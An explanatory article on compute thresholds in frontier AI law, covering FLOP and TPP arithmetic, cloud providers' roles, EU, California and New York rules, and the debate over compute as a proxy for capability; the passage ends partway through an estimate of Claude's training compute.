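# Compute thresholds in frontier AI law and the role of cloud providers

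## What is compute, and who controls it?

In AI policy, "compute" (short for computing power) means both the arithmetic needed to make or run an AI model and the capacity of the machines that do it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Governments have taken an interest in compute because chips are expensive physical objects that officials can count, unlike a model's intelligence or danger. Some laws put duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a stated amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Others restrict who may buy advanced chips or rent time on them.

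Both kinds of law need someone to be responsible for the chips, but it is often unclear who that should be, because the company that trains a model frequently doesn't own the machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, rent most of their compute from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cloud providers are companies that rent out computing power in data centres they operate.

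### FLOP, FLOP/s and TPP

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. For the largest models, that total is 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) or more.

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast hardware can work. Many writers spell it "FLOPS", which readers often confuse with "FLOPs", the plural of FLOP. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, note that regulatory proposals use both totals and speeds, such as 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster (a large group of chips wired to work on one job). The cluster figure is roughly the combined peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chips usually used as a yardstick. Converting between a total and a speed requires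 a length of time, because even a small cluster can reach any total if it runs long enough.

US export-control officials use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which rates the chip itself, regardless of how it is used. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number it handles. The legal definition, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) per second. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations. A chip processes shorter numbers faster but less precisely, and multiplying by the bit length cancels the speed advantage. A TPP of 4,800, one of the levels at which US licence requirements begin, corresponds to 300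 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

Even a careful person can easily overstate the H100's speed. Nvidia lists it at 16 bits as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* (2026), a reference page for users of the university's cluster, explains that this figure assumes "sparsity" and that the value without it is half. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that sparsity is a shortcut that works only when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The export rules use the figure without sparsity, as do most sensible estimates of training compute. That figure is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, which gives a TPP of about 15,800.

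### What the arithmetic is for

Developers use compute in stages. In pre-training, a model predicts what comes next in a very large body of text, while the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure marks the attempts, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Developers call everything after pre-training "post-training".

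Inference is the use of a model, for example to answer a question or write code, without changing its weights. Training can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, the model must produce attempts before they can be scored, and producing them is inference. Someone monitoring the chips during such a training run would therefore see a good deal of inference.

The International AI Safety Report, as covered in heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, finds that more of the progress in AI now comes from post-training. How post-training is counted therefore matters. In its database of models, Epoch AI includes pre-training in a model's total compute, along with the compute used to make any existing model the developer started from, but it records fine-tuning in a separate column. Adding the two columns would also be reasonable and would give a larger total for the same model.

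### How long a cluster takes

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out side by side. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Chips reach only a share of their peak performance because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's database, puts the typical share for large training runs at 30 to 50%.

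Take 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

At that rate the cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, and 10^26 in about 290 days. A developer aiming for 10^26 would rent a bigger cluster rather than wait most of a year for a single run. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

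The training time depends on how much of their peak speed the chips achieve and on the number format. At 30% of peak, the same 10,000 chips need 39 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% they need 23. Number format matters more. An H100's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits as at 16, so a developer who can train at 8 bits and 40% of peak gets there in about 15 days. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit or 16-bit operation as one FLOP, while TPP weights each operation by its bit length. Switching to 8 bits therefore adds more to a total measured in FLOP than to one measured in TPP, and brings the developer to a FLOP threshold sooner.

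The other method counts operations from the design of the model instead of the hardware. For a standard language model, the formula is 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data. Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments that software splits text into. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on one pass through 4.2 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only the active parameters.

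Epoch AI prefers this second method where it has the details, because it avoids guessing what share of the chips' peak speed was used. But it requires the parameter and token counts, which are in the developer's files, while the first method requires the chip count and hours, which whoever runs the machines can supply. Outsiders with neither set of records can make only rough estimates. Epoch AI gives its most speculative estimates, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, a margin of roughly 31 times in either direction. With a margin that wide, a model's actual training compute could be well below 10^25 operations or well above 10^26.

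### One cluster, from factory to model

Suppose the 10,000 H100s sit in one building. Quite a few companies may have some hold on them.

The chip maker, in this case Nvidia, can refuse to sell or decide which chips to sell to whom. After the United States restricted exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia released the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the restricted chips with slower connections between them and, for the H800, weaker 64-bit performance. A revised rule in 2023 restricted those too. The maker has much less control over a chip once it is sold. Al Ramiah and colleagues would like chips to have built-in caps on FLOP, but they concede that not all mechanisms that depend on modified hardware are ready to deploy.

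The hardware owner has legal title. It may be the cloud provider or a leasing company with no computer engineers. It can sell the chips, decline to renew a lease, or repossess them if payments stop, but all of these take time.

The data-centre operator runs the building and supplies power and cooling. Including Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts at full load, and the operator can cut off that power within seconds. It can also tell from the power meter that the chips are in use, but it can learn little about what they are computing.

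The cloud provider runs the software that divides the hardware among customers. It can suspend a machine or close an account, and it keeps usage logs for billing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a cloud service partly by metering, which means that the provider and customer can monitor, control and report usage. It is harder to determine how much the logs reveal about a training run.

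A user may get compute through a reseller, which buys capacity from the cloud provider in bulk and sells it on. The account with the cloud provider is then in the reseller's name. The reseller presumably knows who its customer is and can cut that customer off, while the cloud provider may know only that a large buyer is using a lot of chips.

The customer signs the contract and chooses the workload. If the customer is a subsidiary, the company that matters to a regulator is its ultimate parent, at the top of the chain of ownership. The last party is the developer, whose engineers write the training code and who ends up with the weights. The customer and developer are usually the same company, but one firm can rent chips on another's behalf.

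The companies that supply a training cluster have less control over a model once it has been trained. During training, cutting the electricity stops the run, at least until the developer restarts it elsewhere from the last saved copy. After training, the model is a set of files, called weights, that the developer can move to another provider. Shutting down the original cluster would then not affect the model.

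### Four meanings of "control"

When people say that a company "controls" a cluster, they may mean any of four things. Ownership means holding legal title to the chips. Physical operation means running the building, the power and the cables. Administrative access means having the credentials to start, stop and inspect the machines. A contractual right of use lets a customer run its own work on the machines for a period, at a price.

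Four different companies can own, house, manage and use the same chips. Suppose a leasing company owns 10,000 H100s, a data-centre firm houses them, a cloud provider manages them, and an AI developer has a one-year contract to use them. If a regulator orders "the company in control" to stop a dangerous training run, the leasing company has no way to do so. The data-centre firm can shut the machines down, but cannot tell a dangerous run from a weather simulation. The cloud provider can also shut them down, and has some idea who is paying. The developer knows exactly what is running but, unlike the other three, wants the run to continue.

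Administrative access is divided between the cloud provider and the customer. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a customer rents raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it. The definition in NIST's *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)* gives the provider control of the underlying machinery and the customer control of the operating systems, storage and applications. The H100 also has a "confidential computing" feature, which Nvidia advertises as isolating the customer's entire workload in hardware. If a customer turns it on, the provider can still shut the workload down but has a much harder time inspecting it.

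Real arrangements are often simpler than the four-company case, and some are odder. Google owns a great many chips, runs the data centres and trains its own models in them, so all four kinds of control sit within one corporate group. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. At 40% of peak, a cluster that size can perform 10^25 FLOP in about a day. In a deal like this, the owner's staff might run everything up to the operating system, or the tenant might run all of it, and a regulator would want to know which.

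Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. OpenAI developed the models and takes a share of the revenue, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has no operational control over the computing power that runs them.

Lawmakers who regulate by compute have to make one of these companies responsible for the count, and each choice has a drawback. The developer can work out the total but has the strongest incentive to report a low one. A cloud provider can count chip-hours but may not know what they were used for. The chip seller is easy to regulate at the time of sale, but the chips haven't been used yet, so there is no compute to count.

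US export rules place duties on chip suppliers that depend on who their buyers' customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on sales of certain chips to China, requires the exporter to certify that the buyer will screen its own customers, and to list remote users from China and seven other places, including users whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a further rule in November requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

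Another problem for laws that count training compute is that a developer can split the total among cloud providers. Suppose the developer in the example rents 10,000 H100s from one provider for 15 days, then copies the half-trained weights to a second provider and finishes the run on another 10,000 there. Training the model takes 10^25 FLOP, but each provider supplies about half of that and has no record of the rest, so only the developer can calculate the total.

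## Which laws count compute, and whom do they bind?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York tie legal duties to a model's training compute and leave the counting to the developer. They apply equally whether the developer owns or rents its chips. An earlier US executive order, issued in 2023, also counted the hardware itself and required whoever held it to report.

| Instrument | Threshold | Who must act | Status in December 2026 |
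|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California, for models with a link to New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
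| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations for a model, 10^20 operations per second for a cluster | The developer for models, the holder of the hardware for clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |

### The EU's line at 10^25

The AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can do a wide range of tasks competently. Their providers' duties are mostly paperwork, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

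Because capability is hard to establish before a model exists, the legislators added a presumption that a model is in the top class once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed other parts of the act in July 2026 but not this threshold. The Commission, which enforces this part of the act, must amend the threshold when technological change makes that necessary. It can also designate a model below the threshold as top-class if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

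These obligations bind the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if company A pays company B to build a model and then releases it, A is the provider. A is still the provider if it uploads its model to a repository that company C hosts. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the chips, so a developer that rents all of them is still a provider, and a cloud company doesn't become one just by renting out machines. Developers outside the EU are also covered if their models reach the EU market.

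A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can start before training does. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, it starts when the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run begins. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has to notify the Commission before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep tracking its total compute for as long as it develops the model.

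The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It might use actual or forecast benchmark scores to show that the model falls well short of the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission will take into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because in its view the model still poses the risk the safeguards are meant to manage. Filing arguments doesn't suspend any of the provider's duties.

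The standard for a successful rebuttal changes over time, because the Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. The provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have had almost no case in 2023, when GPT-4 was new, but would have a much better one by late 2026, even though the threshold is the same.

A provider whose model remains classified as having systemic risk must test the model, including with adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model and what the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls its "physical infrastructure". Protecting the infrastructure is awkward for a developer that rents it, because the developer is responsible for the security of buildings it doesn't run and has to obtain that security by contract. Open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, but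 not if they have systemic risk.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a provider to withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) describes talks with companies as the Commission's first tool and these powers as a fallback.

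### What goes into the European total

The European Commission's guidelines are the most detailed official account of how to count training compute. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and any inference used to make private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. By the same logic, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning presumably count too, even those that score badly. The guidelines give no example for reinforcement learning, although developers now use a lot of compute on it.

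The Commission lets providers leave out several things:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
- training the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another

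The distillation exclusion matters most. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a large model, then uses its outputs to train a small one for 8 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate those outputs. The small model falls below the threshold, though it may have acquired much of the large model's ability. The large model may still be covered, even if the developer never sells access to it. The Commission treats a model as being on the market when a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service for others, and making training data for a commercial model arguably fits that description.

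All operations count equally, whatever the number format, so a developer that trains at 8 bits gets no discount for its lower precision.

The provider can choose its own estimation method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

The total also grows if the provider keeps training the model after release, because the Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold a year later.

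Different rules apply when another company does the extra training. As a rough test, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a modified model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the threshold takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission itself. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level.

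### California's 10^26, and the person who used it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained on broad data for general use with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

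A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used or intends to use that much computing power. The word "used" covers chips a company rents as well as chips it owns.

The heavier duties depend on revenue as well as compute. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a big technology company counts as large, while an independent one with the same model may not.

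Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

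Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Analysts for the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risk.

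The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller company that trains above 10^26 still has a legal duty to publish and report, but the Attorney General cannot fine it under that clause for failing to do so.

### New York's version

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act originally covered models that passed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

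The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the compute threshold and the revenue test. It differs mostly in administration. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts, and it must help pay for the office that runs the scheme. Fines, which again apply only to large developers, reach $3 million for repeat violations.

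New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, a limit that California's law doesn't have. A developer based elsewhere that rents a cluster in Buffalo might be covered even if it never sells its model in New York, because it would seem to be developing the model partly in the state. The duties would still fall on the developer, not the data centre's operator.

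### The order that also counted clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set two compute thresholds. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry.

The threshold for models was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the figure California and New York later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10^23. Companies developing models above either threshold, or intending to, had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests.

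The cluster threshold applied to machines in a single data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model on it or switched it on.

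When a developer rented a cluster, the duty to report the cluster and the duty to report the model fell on different parties. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1, which is about three times the size of the order's threshold. Had the order still been in force, xAI would have reported the cluster, Anthropic would have reported any model it trained there above 10^26 operations, and officials would have had to match the two reports. The wording "acquired, developed or possessed" is also loose. If a leasing company bought the chips and a data-centre firm housed them, both might have had to report the same machines.

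The two numbers were to apply until the Commerce Department issued a definition. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Officials lost a direct record of where the largest clusters were, and neither state law replaces that record.

### One model, two clusters and a fine-tuner

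To see how the definitions apply, suppose a developer in London with revenue of $200 million rents 60,000 H100s in Texas and runs them for 29 days at 40% of their peak speed, using about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then copies the half-trained weights to another 60,000 rented H100s in Japan, where 34 more days of training add 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Training takes a total of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer releases the finished model in Europe and the United States. A second firm then licenses the weights and fine-tunes them with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

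The developer has to add up the compute from the two runs. Under EU law, it should have notified the Commission before the chips in Texas started running, since it already planned to pass 10^25 operations. It also needs an authorised representative in the Union. In California it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must publish a transparency report and file incident reports. From January, New York will require much the same.

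The two cloud providers have no obligations under any of these laws. The old executive order wouldn't have covered the clusters either, because each has a peak of about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, below the order's threshold. The same 120,000 chips in one American building would have exceeded it, so splitting the run between two sites would have avoided the cluster report without changing the model.

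Whether the second firm is bound in the EU depends on whether it knows or can estimate the compute used to train the original model. A third of that compute is about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so at 2 × 10^25 the firm is well under the limit. But if the developer keeps its total secret and the firm can't estimate it, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10^24, and the firm has used six times the limit. It would then count as a provider and have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for a model with systemic risk. The developer can spare its customers this problem by telling them the total.

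The answer under EU law could depend on whom the second firm is working for and whether it holds the weights. If it were fine-tuning on the developer's behalf, the extra 2 × 10^25 FLOP would count toward the developer's total. If it were fine-tuning through an online service, without holding the weights, the Commission would look at who controls the weights to decide which company had modified the model.

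California's text is harder to apply to the fine-tuner. Its final model is plainly a frontier model, at 1.5 × 10^26 operations. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used" enough compute to pass the threshold, and this firm has used only 2 × 10^25. The more natural reading is that each person counts only the compute it used, so the fine-tuner is not a frontier developer. One could also argue that the firm should add the original run to its own, because the law includes "the original training run" in a model's total.

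That reading leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company adds another 6 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model under California's law, at 1.2 × 10^26. But it has no frontier developer, because neither company has used 10^26. In the EU, both companies would be providers. New York's law could close part of the gap, because it defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. That might cover two companies that planned the split together, but not an unrelated company that simply downloaded the weights.

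SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have directly covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It also had a $100 million cost test that priced compute at average cloud rates, so a developer with its own data centre couldn't have avoided the test by pointing to its lower costs.

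### Who checks the number?

Under all of these laws, the compute figure comes from the developer. The Commission receives the most detail, with an estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the provider arrived at it. It can now ask for more information and fine a provider that should have notified it but didn't. But it must first suspect a problem, and a company that puts its total at 7 × 10^24, below the threshold, has no reason to send a notification.

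California gets less information from developers. A developer that puts its total compute at 9 × 10^25 files nothing, and one that puts it at 2 × 10^26 must file a transparency report but can leave the number out. The legislators seem to have seen the problem, because they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

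New York's office will be able to decide what goes into a disclosure statement, and could ask for compute totals. But only a developer that considers itself covered will file one, and none of the three laws requires cloud providers to hand over usage records to check the developer's total.

### The argument over a federal number

The United States has no federal compute threshold for models. A proposal for one became public in October 2026, when Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's and New York's. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a model could be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,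 the same figures as in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the compute threshold within days. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of his post, in which he said that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

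Anthropic's public replies have been more general. A spokesperson told reporters that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Safety advocates meanwhile attacked the bill from the opposite side, because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will rewrite part of it. Neither of Anthropic's replies defends 10^25 as the right number.

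Sacks has a point about cost. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 7 million H100-hours, which would cost about $17 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $174 million at the same price. Both costs fall as chips improve, so any fixed compute threshold covers smaller companies each year.

The phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to support. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025, from 12 developers. The number must be higher by now, but it started from a dozen companies, and most start-ups build on other people's models without training anything near that size. His figure of 10^27 is also an estimate, since leading developers seldom publish their totals. If it is right, the state laws' threshold is ten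 times too low by his own standard.

The EU has applied a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since August 2025, with two forms of flexibility that a federal bill could copy. A provider can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can raise the threshold without new legislation. California's revenue test would protect small companies more directly, but a small company with a very capable model would face lighter duties. Which of these is best depends a good deal on whether a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can do anything dangerous.

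## How well does training compute stand in for capability?

Laws that set compute thresholds assume that models trained with more compute are usually more capable, and that more capable models could do more damage.

Training compute is a sound rough guide to capability. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy, and nobody in this debate expects a model trained with 10^20 FLOP to match one trained with 10^26. People disagree about whether a legal duty can depend on one particular number, and about how long that number stays right.

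### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the fullest defence of these thresholds. Developers have reached higher capabilities through ever larger training runs, and many of those capabilities are dual-use. A model that can find security holes for a company's engineers can also find them for a criminal, so larger runs bring more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for that risk, but argue that it is better than the alternatives on practical grounds.

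A developer can calculate training compute from records it already has, whereas capability is hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the leading models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. If the EU had defined its top class by a benchmark score in 2023, it would probably have needed a new benchmark before the duties began.

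A developer can also estimate compute before it starts training, which it can't do with test results. Outsiders can check the figure, at least in principle, because a big run needs thousands of chips that somebody sold, housed and powered. Small developers need no special exemption from a compute threshold, because they can't afford enough compute to reach it.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger a notification and a closer review to decide what safety measures the model needs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a study of how to govern models once they are in use, reports that Matteo Pistillo and co-authors similarly support thresholds as a practical tool but also want capability evaluations and monitoring after release.

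False alarms are tolerable in a filter like this, since the developer of a weak model that crosses the threshold loses only some time and money. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because nobody then examines it more closely. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a capable model that falls below 10^25 FLOP. California and New York have no such provision, so compute determines which models their laws cover.

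California's legislators wanted much the same things from a threshold as Heim and Koessler did. When the California Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions each year, it has to weigh how simple the test is, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A threshold based on capability would do badly on all three criteria.

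### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who ran the research lab at the AI company Cohere, calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly for a fixed number to track it.

Her best-known evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, from her own lab, beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. She also found that, on a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models above 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. She attributes these results to cleaner training data, better training methods and techniques such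 as instruction fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of people's requests and good answers.

These comparisons overstate the problem somewhat, because they use parameter counts rather than training compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute. That is still a large gap in compute for Llama 3 to have overcome less than a year after Falcon's release.

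Hooker also objected that the laws defined FLOP so loosely that developers could exploit the gaps. The European Commission has since published detailed rules for counting it. When she wrote, no model in use had reached 10^26 FLOP, and she argued that the US threshold therefore addressed only imagined future risks, but developers likely passed it in 2025.

She was right that neither the US nor the EU had justified its threshold. As she shows, researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so it is hard to see how anyone could have justified one. A threshold set too high becomes "decorative", in her word, while one set too low gives officials more reports than they can handle.

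*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by Governor Newsom, describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. It concludes that lawmakers should combine compute with other metrics, such as a model's effects once people are using it, and should be ready to replace the metrics as well as adjust the threshold values.

Their report also contains a good argument against relying on compute, though they don't present it as one. It lists eight models as noteworthy examples of the frontier in March 2025, including R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek built R1 on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training that base model comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the one California adopted six months later. The training compute for Alibaba's QwQ-32B,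 also among the eight, comes to a similar amount.

### Anthropic's models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. Some of the models trained below that level advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published the figure in an essay about measuring AI progress, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, explained what it meant for regulation. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power Claude used, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网).

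These models therefore fall below the thresholds in California and New York, and would have fallen below the one in President Biden's executive order. California does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases such a model. Anthropic presumably still has the general duties of a frontier developer under state law, since "most" suggests that it has trained at least one model above the threshold. But a company that used equally efficient methods and had never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under California's law.

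McCandlish likewise concluded that a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss highly capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

In its disclosure, Anthropic didn't give a total for any model or say which models are under the threshold. It said that many used considerably less than 10^26, but not whether any used less than 10^25, the threshold in Europe. BackslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. That rules out one explanation, that the company counted only pre-training.

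The same discussion shows how an informed outsider got the number wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public clues, had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^26

After the disclosure he revised this to perhaps 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

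6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^25

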